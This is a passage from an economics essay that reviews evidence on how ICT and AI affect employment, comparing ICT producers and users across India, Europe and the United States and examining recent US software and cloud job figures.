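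An earlier draft of *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2017) looks at computer use itself. If demand is now less elastic for manufactured goods than for other products, computers should have eliminated more jobs in manufacturing than elsewhere. Between 1984 and 2007, greater computer use in American industries was associated with significant job losses in manufacturing and a weak increase in employment outside it. The model had not been fitted to these data, so its successful prediction is better evidence than its fit to textiles and steel. However, Bessen inferred the difference in demand from the history of three industries and did not measure it for each industry in the test. Manufacturers also faced far more foreign competition than most service firms, which could explain some of the difference in employment.

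There is also evidence against the idea that ICT made the industries that used it grow. Spiezia and colleagues cite a study by Acemoglu and others of American manufacturing from 1980 to 2009. If ICT lowered costs and prices, productivity and output should both have grown faster in the industries that used it most, but leaving out the computer makers, they did not.

### Separating labour saving from extra demand

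Spiezia and colleagues tried to estimate the two effects separately, using data for OECD countries from 1995 to 2012. They measured progress in ICT by the fall in its user cost, the yearly cost of using the equipment and software. They then estimated how far a 1 per cent fall in that cost reduced the labour needed for a given output, and how far lower prices and higher incomes raised demand:

| Sector | Fall in labour at constant output after a 1% fall in ICT user cost (%) | Overall effect of ICT on labour demand in most countries |
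|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 0.26 | Negative |
| Information and communication | 0.18 | Negative |
| Business services | 0.18 | Negative |
| Trade, transport and accommodation | 0.16 | Negative |
| Agriculture | 0.16 | Slightly positive |

The overall effect was also negative in financial services. It was positive in construction and in culture, recreation and other services, and slightly positive in government and care. The sectors that lost labour demand therefore include the classic ICT users (finance, trade and business services), while most of those that gained it are non-ICT industries. For adopters, this is close to the pattern expected under the opposing view.

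The job losses in finance are surprising because finance and construction were the only two sectors in which both domestic customers and foreign buyers responded more than proportionally to lower prices. The cost of equipment probably explains them. If ICT accounts for 5 per cent of an industry's costs, a 1 per cent fall in the user cost of ICT lowers total costs by only 0.05 per cent. Even with an η of 2, output then rises by just 0.1 per cent. If labour per unit falls by 0.18 per cent, as in business services, the industry needs fewer workers. Bessen's simple condition does not apply because the firm has to buy computers to replace labour, so its price falls by much less than its productivity rises. The same would be true of a firm that replaces staff with AI and pays a lot to run it.

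Customers responded weakly to the price of culture and recreation, but labour demand in the industry still rose because customers spent a growing share of their income on it as they became richer.

These estimates measure how ICT changed labour demand relative to what it would otherwise have been, so they do not show which sectors shrank. Business services had a negative estimate, yet its share of all hours worked rose more than any other sector's over roughly the same period. The underlying data are also weak. User costs were not available for individual industries, so Spiezia and colleagues estimated them, and they filled gaps in some countries' figures with data from other countries.

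For the economy as a whole, they found that ICT had no long-run effect on labour demand, because cheaper computers reduced labour per unit of output and raised output by the same proportion. They estimated how easily firms substitute ICT for labour, but took the rise in output from economic theory, which predicts that total demand rises in proportion as prices fall. The finding of no long-run effect therefore depends on that theoretical assumption.

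When ICT becomes cheaper, prices fall and firms at first hire more people, because they cannot change their methods at once. Later they replace some of those people with equipment, and employment falls below its original level before it recovers. Spiezia and colleagues estimate that the negative effect disappears after about five years. Spiezia (2018), in *ICT Investments and Labour Demand in OECD Countries*, applies a similar method to 19 countries and estimates about 20 years. These estimates differ too much for either to be a safe guide to how long job losses from AI would last.

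In the 2018 estimates, ICT investment raised labour demand in every country studied between the early 1990s and 2007, by a total of 4 per cent in the United States and 7 per cent in Denmark, Japan and the Netherlands. After 2007 it reduced labour demand slightly in almost all of them, as ICT costs fell more slowly and the delayed effects of earlier investment took hold. The model includes only progress built into equipment and software, so it may leave out gains from reorganising work around them, which could save labour or raise sales.

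### Did firms that used more ICT need fewer workers?

Both views assume that adoption reduces the labour needed for each unit of output. Pantea, Biagi and Sabadash (2014) tested this assumption in *Are ICT Displacing Workers?*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, using data on individual firms in Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom between 2007 and 2010. They measured ICT use in three ways: the share of employees with broadband access, the share with mobile internet, and the share of sales made online. They compared each firm's yearly change in ICT use with its yearly change in employment, holding its output, capital and average wage constant.

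At any one time, firms that used more ICT generally had fewer workers for the same output. But firms that increased their use did not usually cut staff relative to output. Of 38 estimates across countries, sectors and measures, 34 showed no statistically significant relationship. Two of the other four, for mobile internet in Polish manufacturing and British services, were negative. So ICT-intensive firms may already have been different, perhaps better managed or quicker to outsource work.

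The comparison held output constant, so it left out any jobs that came from higher sales and can't show that demand offset labour saving. It suggests that there was little labour saving to offset, at least from one year to the next. The result is narrow because giving more employees mobile internet is a small change compared with automating their work, and firms may need several years to reorganise. The period also includes a severe recession, which may have hidden modest effects.

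Pantea and colleagues also did not measure the entry and exit of firms, or the jobs rivals lose when adopters take their business. Those losses can be important. Spiezia cites research by Greenan and Guellec on France, where firms that improved their processes added jobs but the gain disappeared across the whole industry.

### Losses inside an industry, gains outside it

The evidence that productivity growth reduces employment in an industry is stronger when it covers all sources of that growth and a longer period. Autor and Salomons (2017), in *Does Productivity Growth Threaten Employment?*, studied 19 developed countries between 1970 and 2007. When labour productivity in an industry rose by 10 per cent, employment there fell by about 2.5 per cent. In the simple model, employment growth is (η − 1) times productivity growth, so this corresponds to an average η of 0.75, though η may well have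 been above one in some industries.

Each 1 per cent rise in the productivity of other industries, however, went with a rise of 0.3 to 0.6 per cent in an industry's own employment, spread over the same year and the next three. In the version with the most controls, this gain was 0.35 per cent, which was larger than the 0.26 per cent loss associated with the industry's own productivity growth, but the difference was not statistically significant. Population growth affected total employment far more than productivity growth did.

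These results fit the demand view better for the economy as a whole than for the adopting industry. When one industry becomes more productive, its customers have money left over and other businesses get cheaper supplies, but the new jobs may be in other industries. Autor and Salomons find that productivity growth in manufacturing moved workers into services, including health, finance, cleaning and catering.

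They acknowledge that their approach does not firmly establish causation. Employment appears on both sides of the comparison, since productivity is output divided by employment. If a survey counts too few workers in some year, employment appears to fall and productivity to rise, which creates a false negative relationship. As a check, they predicted each industry's productivity growth from the same industry's growth in other countries. The job losses remained in the simpler versions but vanished when they allowed each industry its own trend. They attribute the disappearance to a weakness of the method.

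Felipe, Bajaro and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Technical Progress and Employment*, object to regressing employment growth on productivity growth at all. Because employment growth equals output growth minus productivity growth by definition, the regression leaves out output growth. Its coefficient must equal −1 plus a term that measures how much output growth rose with productivity growth. In the industry estimate, that term is 0.75. In the 1970s, for instance, productivity grew much faster in South Korea than in Australia (4.1 against 1.0 per cent a year), but so did employment (6.3 against 1.4 per cent), because South Korean output was growing by over 10 per cent a year.

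The objection is arithmetically correct, but it does not make the estimate useless. Adding output growth to the regression would force the coefficient to −1 and make it uninformative, as Felipe and colleagues themselves point out. If productivity raises employment by raising output, the regression has to let output vary to capture that effect. But the 0.75 may reflect anything that makes output and productivity rise together, such as a boom or a surge in exports, so it can't simply be read as customers' response to lower prices.

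Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, partly addressed these concerns. They replaced labour productivity with total factor productivity, the part of output growth that added labour and capital do not explain. They measured it by the average for the same industry in other countries, so that a local boom would influence the results less. Employment again fell in the industries where productivity rose, and gains in customer industries and in overall demand reversed the loss. Felipe and colleagues reply that total factor productivity can also be derived from an accounting identity, and so is not an independent measure of technical progress. The measure also includes every kind of progress, so the results cannot show whether AI or robots affect jobs differently from older technology.

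Lakkineni (2025), in *Innovations and Work*, repeated this analysis for 12 countries from 1995 to 2020. Industries with faster productivity growth still lost jobs, and the economy as a whole still gained them, but the net gain was much smaller than in the original analysis. The previously large benefit from more productive suppliers was no longer statistically significant. Lakkineni suggests that recent technologies may be less favourable to employment, but also lists changes in method that could account for the difference.

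The smaller net gain is weak evidence that demand has stopped creating jobs elsewhere. With few controls, a 1 per cent rise in output elsewhere in the economy went with a 0.26 per cent rise in an industry's employment. That effect disappeared under a fuller set of controls, which included a separate allowance for each country in each year. But national demand is nearly the same for every industry in a given country and year, so these controls remove almost all the variation needed to detect the effect. The evidence is firmer for job losses within the industry where productivity rises, because they appear in both periods and remain when Lakkineni allows for longer time lags.

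## The view that AI will cut jobs first among its own producers

A third view holds that AI will cut jobs in the industries that supply it before those that buy it, reversing the order suggested by the Indian figures. Software firms sell AI and use it heavily, and writing code is among the tasks it does best. If jobs tend to disappear where productivity rises fastest, these firms may be among the first to lose jobs to AI.

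### Why software might go first

Second Thoughts' essay *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* asks, "what if this revolution is eating its own?" It gives several reasons to expect this. Engineers at AI companies know firsthand the programming work they are trying to automate. AI models can learn from huge public collections of code, much of it with comments explaining the programmers' choices. AI companies also have a strong motive to automate their own programming, since it could speed up their research. But the essay acknowledges that reasonable people disagree about whether AI has begun to cut tech jobs.

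In February 2026 the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, said that the job title of software engineer could disappear by the end of the year (Munis 2026, *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'*). The same month, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer wrote in a viral post that software engineers would be the first to lose jobs to AI, a post that Vredenburgh and Wong discuss sceptically. Ekkehard Ernst, an economist at the ILO, takes a milder position. He said in an interview that AI was making it harder for young people to enter software engineering, but he also expected the first new jobs from AI to appear in high tech (Chen, *AI's Impact on Jobs Is Overstated, ILO Chief Economist Says*).

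Rising demand for AI products makes the predicted job losses less likely, because an industry whose output grows by 10 per cent a year sheds workers only if output per worker grows by more than 10 per cent.

### Which industries use AI most

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. These are the results for the period ending on 3 May 2026, from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), with the expected rate for all firms from Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*:

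| Sector | Using AI (% of firms) | Expecting to use it within six months (% of firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7 | about 42 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9 | about 39 |
| Retail trade | about 14 | about 17 |
| All firms | 19.8 | 23 |

The rate for all firms has since risen slightly, to just over 21 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed, which cites a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

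Older figures from the survey are not comparable with current ones because the question changed. Until November 2025 the survey asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out uses such as drafting emails. It now asks about AI "in any business function". Yu and colleagues report that 10 per cent of firms answered yes to the old question in late October 2025, while the new one has produced rates of 17 to 20 per cent since December, an increase that comes mostly from the wording.

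Counting firms also gives a small shop the same weight as a large bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Between 50 and 60 per cent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used it. The information sector's lead is therefore clearest among smaller firms.

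The "Information" sector is also a poor stand-in for AI producers. It includes software publishers and cloud firms, but also film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies. It leaves out chip makers, which are classified under manufacturing, and firms that write custom software, which are classified under professional services as computer systems design.

Yu and colleagues used a language model to rate large American companies' use of AI from 1 to 5, based on what the companies wrote in their annual reports to regulators. In 2025, 62 per cent of technology firms scored 4 or 5, meaning that they at least used AI in production and expected it to affect their finances. Technology firms made up two thirds of all companies with those scores. This supports the claim that AI's producers are also its heaviest users. But the researchers found no significant link between AI use and revenue per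 employee, which should rise if AI is replacing staff on a large scale. Annual reports are an imprecise guide to programmers' daily work, so this result is only mild evidence against the view.

### Jobs at chip makers, cloud firms and software firms

AI's producers have not moved together over the past year. The table uses seasonally adjusted figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and those for October 2026 are preliminary:

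| Industry | Jobs, October 2025 | Jobs, October 2026 | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 369,500 | 376,800 | +2.0 |
| Computers and peripheral equipment | 98,200 | 99,700 | +1.5 |
| Communication equipment | 81,100 | 84,000 | +3.6 |
| Non-residential building, including specialist contractors | 3,765,800 | 3,901,200 | +3.6 |
| Cloud, data processing and web hosting | 480,700 | 454,800 | −5.4 |
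| Publishing, including software | 903,500 | 880,000 | −2.6 |
| Computer systems design | 2,379,700 | 2,354,100 | −1.1 |
| All jobs outside farming | 158,408,000 | 159,293,000 | +0.6 |

The three hardware industries gained about 12,000 jobs, while cloud, publishing and computer systems design lost 75,000. Most non-residential building is unrelated to AI, but Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) credits the AI infrastructure boom with supporting construction employment and helping manufacturing to grow again.

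Reports of a slump in tech jobs often use figures for the whole information sector, which includes telecommunications, film and broadcasting. *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reported that the sector lost 23,000 jobs in August, compared with an average loss of 8,000 a month over the previous year. Telecommunications, film and broadcasting accounted for about 70,000 of the 119,000 information jobs lost between October 2025 and October 2026. Wolf Street adds that many information workers moved to workplaces classified under other industries, where they do much the same work.

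Official statistics do not count companies that develop AI models separately, and hiring by these companies barely affects the totals. A developer that grew from 5,000 to 10,000 employees would add about 0.2 per cent to employment in computer systems design, even if all its staff were counted there.

Over a longer period, software jobs have stagnated more than they have fallen. Between 2022 and 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information* series for software publishers rose by 2 per cent, while its annual index for computer systems design fell by 1.5 per cent. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reports a 5 per cent fall in computer systems design since autumn 2022, while total employment rose by about 2.5 per cent. Much of the difference between the two estimates for computer systems design is probably because the annual index includes the self-employed and averages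 the whole of 2022, when the industry was still hiring.

Output tells us more about the effect on elasticity. Combining the employment index with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Sectoral Output for Information* gives the following for software publishers:

| Period | Employment growth (% a year) | Output growth (% a year) | Employment elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–22 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 0.93 |
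| 2022–25 | 0.7 | 9.0 | 0.08 |
| 2020–25 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 0.49 |

(Output here means sales to customers outside the industry, adjusted for inflation, so these elasticities are not strictly comparable with ones based on value added.)

Until 2022, employment at American software publishers grew almost as fast as output, much as it had at India's software and telecommunications firms in the 2000s. Over the next three years, their output grew by about 30 per cent while employment barely rose. In 2025 output rose by 12.1 per cent and output per hour by 12.9 per cent, so total hours worked fell slightly. This is the best evidence in the official figures that AI will cut jobs first among its own producers, but it doesn't show that AI caused the change.

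### Other reasons for the slump in software hiring

The most common rival explanation is that software firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then spent several years correcting this. Employment at software publishers grew by 27 per cent between 2020 and 2022. If many of those workers had too little to do, firms could later raise output without hiring, and the elasticity would drop even if AI had no effect. The five-year elasticity of 0.49 smooths out some of this swing.

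Growth in the information sector's output per hour jumped from 1.3 per cent in 2022 to 8.4 per cent in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information* data. The timing also fits this view, but AI can hardly have caused most of the jump, even if information firms used it at several times the national rate. The Census figures in Yu and colleagues imply that only about 4 per cent of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in October 2023.

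Over-hiring can explain why software firms stopped recruiting in 2023 better than why they have not resumed. Employment at software publishers grew by 9.9 per cent a year between 2017 and 2020. At that pace the index would have reached 160 in 2022, but it reached 168, an excess of about 5 per cent. Normal growth would have absorbed that within a year, yet employment was still almost flat in 2025. Computer systems design had no visible excess. Its index was 118.8 in 2022, and growth at the 2017–19 rate would have put it at 118.3. By 2025 it was about a tenth below that path. Extending a trend is a crude test, and the earlier pace may have depended on low interest rates.

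Software hiring has previously stalled for years without generative AI. After the dotcom crash, employment in computer systems design fell by 12 per cent between 2001 and 2003 and did not pass its 2001 level until 2007. The recent decline is much milder.

The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Higher rates hurt young software companies in particular, because investors pay less for profits far in the future. They also slow hiring elsewhere. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November, defying forecasts* (2026) describes employers struggling with high rates and inflation. General caution could explain slow growth across the economy, but total employment still rose over the year to October 2026 while software and cloud employment fell. Rates could explain that difference only if they affected software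 much more than the average industry, which is plausible for start-ups but less so for large, cash-rich software companies.

A change in American tax law also made programmers more expensive. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for research spending, which includes software development, over five years, or fifteen if the work took place abroad. A firm that earned $1 million and spent it all on programmers in the United States would make no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year. At a tax rate of 21 per cent, it would owe $189,000. This gave small firms without cash reserves a reason to stop hiring.

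Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, but computer systems design lost another 25,600 jobs in the year to October 2026. If the tax rule had been the main cause of the slump, hiring should have begun to recover. Firms may need time to respond, but the tax rule cannot easily account for the latest losses.

Offshoring would reduce software employment in the United States even if the world needed more programmers than ever. It should also reduce the number of Americans in technology occupations across all industries. CompTIA's *Technology occupations grow across US economy despite staffing pullback at tech companies* (2026) reports that this number rose in August. This suggests that some of the work moved to other American employers, though one month of data cannot rule out offshoring. Hiring at India's large IT-services firms could also provide evidence,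 but it would be hard to interpret because AI could be reducing the number of people they need while more work arrives from abroad.

None of these explanations rules out AI as a further cause. A firm that overhired in 2021 and faced higher borrowing costs in 2023 might now use AI to avoid replacing staff who leave. These explanations can account for the early part of the slump without AI. The case for AI is stronger from 2025, when productivity at software publishers rose sharply even though the excess staff from the pandemic should have been gone by then.

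### Could cheaper software create more work for developers?

The demand view gives another reason to doubt that software jobs will keep falling. Many businesses want programs that cost too much to write today. If AI makes programming cheap enough, they may order so much more software that developers have more work in total, as weavers did when cloth became cheap.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once its abilities pass some threshold. They say this is true even of software, which has few regulatory barriers, so most other professions should be better protected (quoted in Willison 2026). Willison also notes that in March 2025 New York became the first state to ask about AI in the notices employers file before mass layoffs, and concludes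 that the data still do not show AI causing mass unemployment. These notices are limited evidence, because employers may not want to blame AI and the notices do not count jobs that firms decide never to fill.

Other evidence suggests that demand for programmers is still growing, but more slowly. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* describes a Federal Reserve Board study in which job growth slowed sharply, but did not turn negative, in programming-heavy occupations. These occupations account for about 3.7 per cent of American workers. In the study, programmers make up about 45 per cent of the workforce in IT services, the highest share of any industry. Employment in computer systems design, which covers much of that work, hardly changed between March and July 2026 and was only slightly lower by October. Software engineers are therefore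 very unlikely to have disappeared by the end of the year.

Recruitment has picked up. CompTIA (2026), a technology trade association, reported in October that employer demand for tech workers had reached a three-year high. Software developers were the most sought-after, with 46,082 job advertisements in July, according to CompTIA figures published by CBINEWS (2026), a Chinese trade site. Fortune (2026) reported that IBM said in February it was tripling its entry-level hiring, including of software developers. But advertisements and announcements are weaker evidence than payrolls, and the same CompTIA figures showed that technology occupations lost about 26,000 jobs in July.

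Wages in computer systems design also rose by 16.7 per cent after autumn 2022, against 7.5 per cent nationally, according to Dallas Fed research cited by Fortune. If employers simply wanted fewer programmers, pay growth in the industry would normally lag behind the national rate. But average pay also rises when firms stop hiring beginners, who earn the least, so the figure does not prove that demand is strong.

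Prices show little sign yet of the cuts that are supposed to produce the extra demand. The producer price index for the information sector was almost unchanged between July and October 2026. But that period is short, the sector is broad, and the index could miss the falling cost of software that firms write for themselves. If AI lets a bank build a program it used to buy, the bank may hire developers while the software publisher loses a sale. Cheaper software could then raise the number of developers in the economy and still reduce employment among AI's producers.

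### Splitting AI's producers into separate groups

AI producers are no longer a useful single group for predicting jobs. Chip makers, server makers and data-centre builders sell physical things, and their employment depends heavily on how much other companies invest in AI. That investment is adding jobs now, but they could disappear quickly, because construction crews have nothing to build once the orders stop.

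Software publishers and computer systems designers should be treated as adopters of AI as well as producers. If output per hour at software publishers kept growing by 12.9 per cent a year, as in 2025, output would have to grow equally fast to keep total hours steady, and few industries manage that for long. Cloud firms need a separate forecast because much of what they sell is computing capacity, which they can expand by adding machines and relatively few staff.

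The split is almost the reverse of India's in the 2000s, when software services added jobs nearly as fast as output and hardware makers had a low employment elasticity. Indian software firms largely sold programmers' time, and AI reduces the time it takes to write a given program.

The stronger claim, that AI's producers will lose jobs before anyone else, has less support. American insurers, which adopt AI rather than produce it, cut 3 per cent of their jobs in the year to October 2026. That is a larger share than publishing or computer systems design lost, but a smaller share than cloud and data processing lost.

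## Whether the ICT-era pattern held across countries, periods and measures

India's figures cover only two five-year periods in one country. They are useful for forecasts about AI only if similar industries behaved similarly in other countries, in other years and under other measures of output and ICT use. Europe and the United States are a good check because economists tracked the same three groups of industries there through the late-1990s boom.

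### Productivity growth in Europe and the United States

The most useful comparison comes from van Ark, Inklaar and McGuckin (2003), in *ICT and productivity in Europe and the United States*. It covers 51 industries in the United States and eleven EU countries. These are its figures for the growth of output per worker, in per cent a year:

| Group | EU, 1990–95 | EU, 1995–2000 | US, 1990–95 | US, 1995–2000 |
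|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT-producing manufacturing | 11.1 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 23.7 |
| ICT-producing services | 4.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| ICT-using manufacturing | 3.1 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| ICT-using services | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Non-ICT manufacturing | 3.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Non-ICT services | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Other non-ICT industries | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| **Whole economy** | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

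After 1995, productivity growth in American ICT-using services nearly tripled, from 1.9 to 5.4 per cent a year. In the EU it rose only from 1.1 to 1.4 per cent, although European firms could buy the same equipment. Three industries (wholesale trade, retail trade and securities dealing) account for 0.9 points of the 1.1-point gap between American and European productivity growth. Banks and insurers, which also use ICT heavily, contributed almost nothing to the gap.

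In *Changing Gear*, van Ark and colleagues tested whether productivity grew faster in ICT-using industries than in non-ICT industries in each of 16 countries. Between 1995 and 2000 it did in 15 of them, but the difference was statistically significant in only four: the United States, Canada, Norway and, more weakly, Britain. In the early 1990s it was significant only in the United States and Norway. In most of these countries, then, there is little evidence that heavy ICT use saved labour, let alone that it eliminated jobs.

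The American acceleration appears over different periods and whether one counts workers or hours. Van Ark (2005), in *Does the European Union Need to Revive Productivity Growth?*, measured output per hour over longer periods and found that its growth in American ICT-using services rose from 1.9 per cent a year in 1979–95 to 5.3 per cent in 1995–2002. In the EU it fell from 2.0 to 1.7 per cent, whereas the earlier figures show a small rise. The European change is so small that its direction depends on the measure.

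*Transatlantic Technologies*, a study of the United States and ten western European countries from 1977 to 2015, finds that productivity growth slowed on both sides of the Atlantic after 2005 and concludes that the benefits of ICT were temporary. A forecast that treated the American boom of 1995–2005 as the normal effect of heavy ICT use would have been wrong about the following decade.

### Similar growth in hours, different elasticities

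Calculating an elasticity also requires figures for output or employment growth. *An analysis of EU and US productivity developments* (Denis, McMorrow and Röger, 2004), a European Commission paper, covers the ten industries that contributed most to productivity growth in 1996–2000. It reports how much each industry added to the growth of total hours worked and total output. Dividing an industry's contribution by its share of the total gives its own growth rate. American retailers, for example, added 0.11 points to the growth of hours and accounted for 10.5 per cent of all hours, so their hours grew by about 1.0 per cent a year. The same calculation puts their output growth at 7.7 per cent, which gives an elasticity of 0.14.

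These are the results for the large ICT-using services and for telecommunications, an ICT producer (growth is in per cent a year):

| Industry | US hours | US output | US elasticity | EU hours | EU output | EU elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 1.5 | 9.8 | 0.15 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.49 |
| Retail trade | 1.0 | 7.7 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.41 |
| Financial services | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.31 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0.16 |
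| **These three users together** | 1.4 | 8.2 | 0.17 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 0.34 |
| Post and telecommunications | 2.5 | 8.8 | 0.29 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 0.06 |

(The published contributions are rounded to two decimal places, so the European elasticities for finance and telecommunications are especially rough.)

Hours worked in retailing grew equally fast in the United States and the EU, but output grew about three times as fast in the United States, so the European elasticity was three times as high. The lower American elasticity therefore does not show that American retailers used computers to avoid hiring. In finance, the American elasticity was higher than the European one.

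Retailers in the two regions also worked under different laws. Van Ark suggests that limits on opening hours, planning rules and labour law may have slowed European retail productivity growth, but acknowledges that their effect is hard to quantify. In 2005 German shops could open only between 6 a.m. and 8 p.m., and French planning restrictions applied to stores of 300 square metres or more, compared with 1,200 in Germany. If these rules slowed productivity growth, employment elasticity in retail, a heavy user of ICT, depended on regulation as well as technology.

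India's law, accounting and consulting firms cut staff as their ICT intensity rose, but employment in professional services grew in the United States and the EU. Van Ark and colleagues report that between 1995 and 2000 the sector's share of total employment rose from 3.1 to 3.4 per cent in the United States and from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent in the EU. Total employment also grew, so the number of people working in the sector rose by about a fifth in the United States and a quarter in the EU.

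Results for ICT-producing services were just as mixed. Telecommunications had an elasticity of 0.29 in the United States and 0.06 in the EU, compared with 0.79 to 0.97 in India. American computer services were more like India's software industry. In van Ark's figures, their productivity fell between 1995 and 2002, which means that hours grew faster than output. This is the best support in the Western data for the claim that producers hire as fast as they grow, and it comes from the kind of labour-intensive work that also drove hiring in India.

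### Computer makers before and after the 2001 crash

Computer manufacturing is the clearest counter-example among the producers. Between 1995 and 2000, output per worker in the American computer industry grew by 52.3 per cent a year, enough to multiply it about eightfold in five years. The industry's share of American employment, which averaged 0.18 per cent, fell by 0.05 percentage points. In Europe, the industry's productivity grew by 49.3 per cent a year, and its share of employment also fell.

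Computer manufacturing's share of employment fell by enough to reduce the number of jobs in the industry, even though total American employment was growing. Denis and colleagues put that growth at 2 per cent a year, which implies that the number of workers making computers fell by about a sixth. Their figures for office machinery also show hours falling while output grew by roughly 50 per cent a year, so the elasticity was slightly negative, at about −0.1.

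Productivity at semiconductor makers grew equally fast, at 52.9 per cent a year, but their hours rose slightly because output grew even faster. Their elasticity was still below 0.1.

Mann (2012), in *Information Technology Intensity, Diffusion, and Job Creation*, used a census of American business establishments to track employment from the beginning of 2001 to the end of 2009. Employment at IT hardware producers fell 39.7 per cent, from 1.59 million to 0.96 million. Producers of software and IT services also struggled for two years after the 2001 crash, but they began adding jobs again in 2004 and ended the period with 3.2 per cent more workers.

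Automation was probably not the only cause of the job losses in hardware, since some of the work had moved to factories abroad. By Mann's account, software added $2.3 trillion to American GDP between 2000 and 2010, but software and hardware together added only $305 billion, because the country imported so much equipment. The study has no matching output figures for the hardware group, so it cannot separate jobs lost to productivity from jobs lost to foreign production. It does show that hardware workers lost jobs even though the whole economy wanted the technology they supplied.

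### How quality-adjusted prices change the elasticity

A computer maker's measured output depends on how statisticians adjust for quality. If this year's machine costs the same as last year's but is much faster, a quality-adjusted price index records a fall in price. The same sales revenue then counts as more real output.

If an industry's employment grows by 2 per cent a year and its output by 8 per cent, its employment elasticity is 0.25. If quality-adjusted prices raise measured output growth to 20 per cent, the elasticity falls to 0.10, even though employment growth is unchanged.

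In the 1990s the United States, Canada and France adjusted computer prices for quality, while many other countries compared the prices of matching models and missed much of the improvement in quality. To make the figures comparable, van Ark and colleagues applied American price indices to every country, adjusted for differences in general inflation. With these indices, productivity in the EU's ICT-producing manufacturing grew by 13.8 per cent a year in 1995–2000, compared with 10.1 per cent with national indices.

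The gap is much larger for some individual countries. The table uses productivity figures from *Changing Gear*, by van Ark and colleagues, and shows what the elasticity would have been if employment had grown by 2 per cent a year in each place:

| | Productivity growth, American price indices (% a year) | Productivity growth, national price indices (% a year) | Elasticity, American indices | Elasticity, national indices |
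|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 13.8 | 10.1 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Germany | 13.7 | 6.8 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| United Kingdom | 16.1 | 5.5 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Ireland | 42.3 | 8.6 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Sweden | 1.1 | 21.1 | 0.65 | 0.09 |

Depending on the price index used, the same hiring would give Sweden's ICT manufacturers one of the highest employment elasticities in Europe or one of the lowest. Elasticities for hardware makers in two countries are therefore comparable only if both countries measure prices in the same way. Productivity growth across the whole EU economy is 1.4 per cent a year with either set of indices, because these industries produced only 1.6 per cent of GDP.

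Official statistics probably miss some improvements in the quality of services. Van Ark and colleagues cite an estimate that they understated output growth in some American industries by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. If a service industry's employment grew by 1 per cent and its measured output by 3 per cent, an error of that size would mean its true elasticity was 0.22, not 0.33. Statistics that adjust for quality in computers but not in services will therefore understate the employment elasticity of hardware makers relative to that of service firms.

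### Heavy users lost jobs in manufacturing and gained them in services

Later studies extend the record to the 2000s and beyond, though few calculate elasticity in the same way. The closest is Görkey's *Does ICT Industry Experience Jobless Growth?*, which covers OECD countries from 1999 to 2016. When ICT output rose by 1 per cent, ICT employment rose by 0.21 per cent in the same year and by 0.34 per cent after three years. This response was weaker than in industry as a whole or in the whole economy, and it weakened further after 2008. Exports had no statistically significant effect on ICT employment, whereas foreign demand had driven India's software boom.

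These estimates count against the idea that ICT producers generally have a high elasticity, but they are regression slopes, which can differ widely from ratios like India's. A single figure for the ICT industry also combines computer factories with software firms, which had very different records.

The most detailed evidence on ICT-using industries comes from France. In *ICT, productivity and employment in French manufacturing industries*, Chevalier and Luciani (2017) built industry figures from company accounts for 1994–2007. They measured ICT intensity as the share of office and computing equipment in an industry's investment, averaged over the period, and tested whether employment in the more intensive industries diverged from employment in the rest.

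Employment fell gradually in ICT-using manufacturing. The losses were concentrated in 80 low-technology industries, which compete mainly on price, and were milder in 130 industries that do more research. Repeating the analysis on American data gave the same contrast. Administrative staff also fared better than production workers where ICT intensity was high. In services, however, greater ICT intensity went with more jobs and higher sales but had no clear effect on productivity.

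The result for research-intensive manufacturing depends on the method. When Chevalier and Luciani used broader industry groups and let ICT intensity vary from year to year, greater intensity was associated with higher employment in these industries, whereas the finer data had shown a mild decline. In low-technology manufacturing, greater intensity was associated with lower employment under both methods.

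Outsourcing may explain part of the contrast between manufacturing and services. If a factory uses computers to hand its bookkeeping to an outside firm, the job moves from manufacturing to services but doesn't disappear. French manufacturers' purchases of services grew twice as fast as their total purchases between 1970 and 2013. The French service group also differs from the usual one because it excludes wholesale trade and finance but includes computer consultancies, which produce ICT.

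Mann's American figures for 2001–09 point the same way:

| Group | Change in employment, 2001–09 (%) |
|---|---|
| IT-intensive manufacturing | −34.3 |
| Other manufacturing | −16.8 |
| IT-intensive services | +5.1 |
| Other services | +1.5 |

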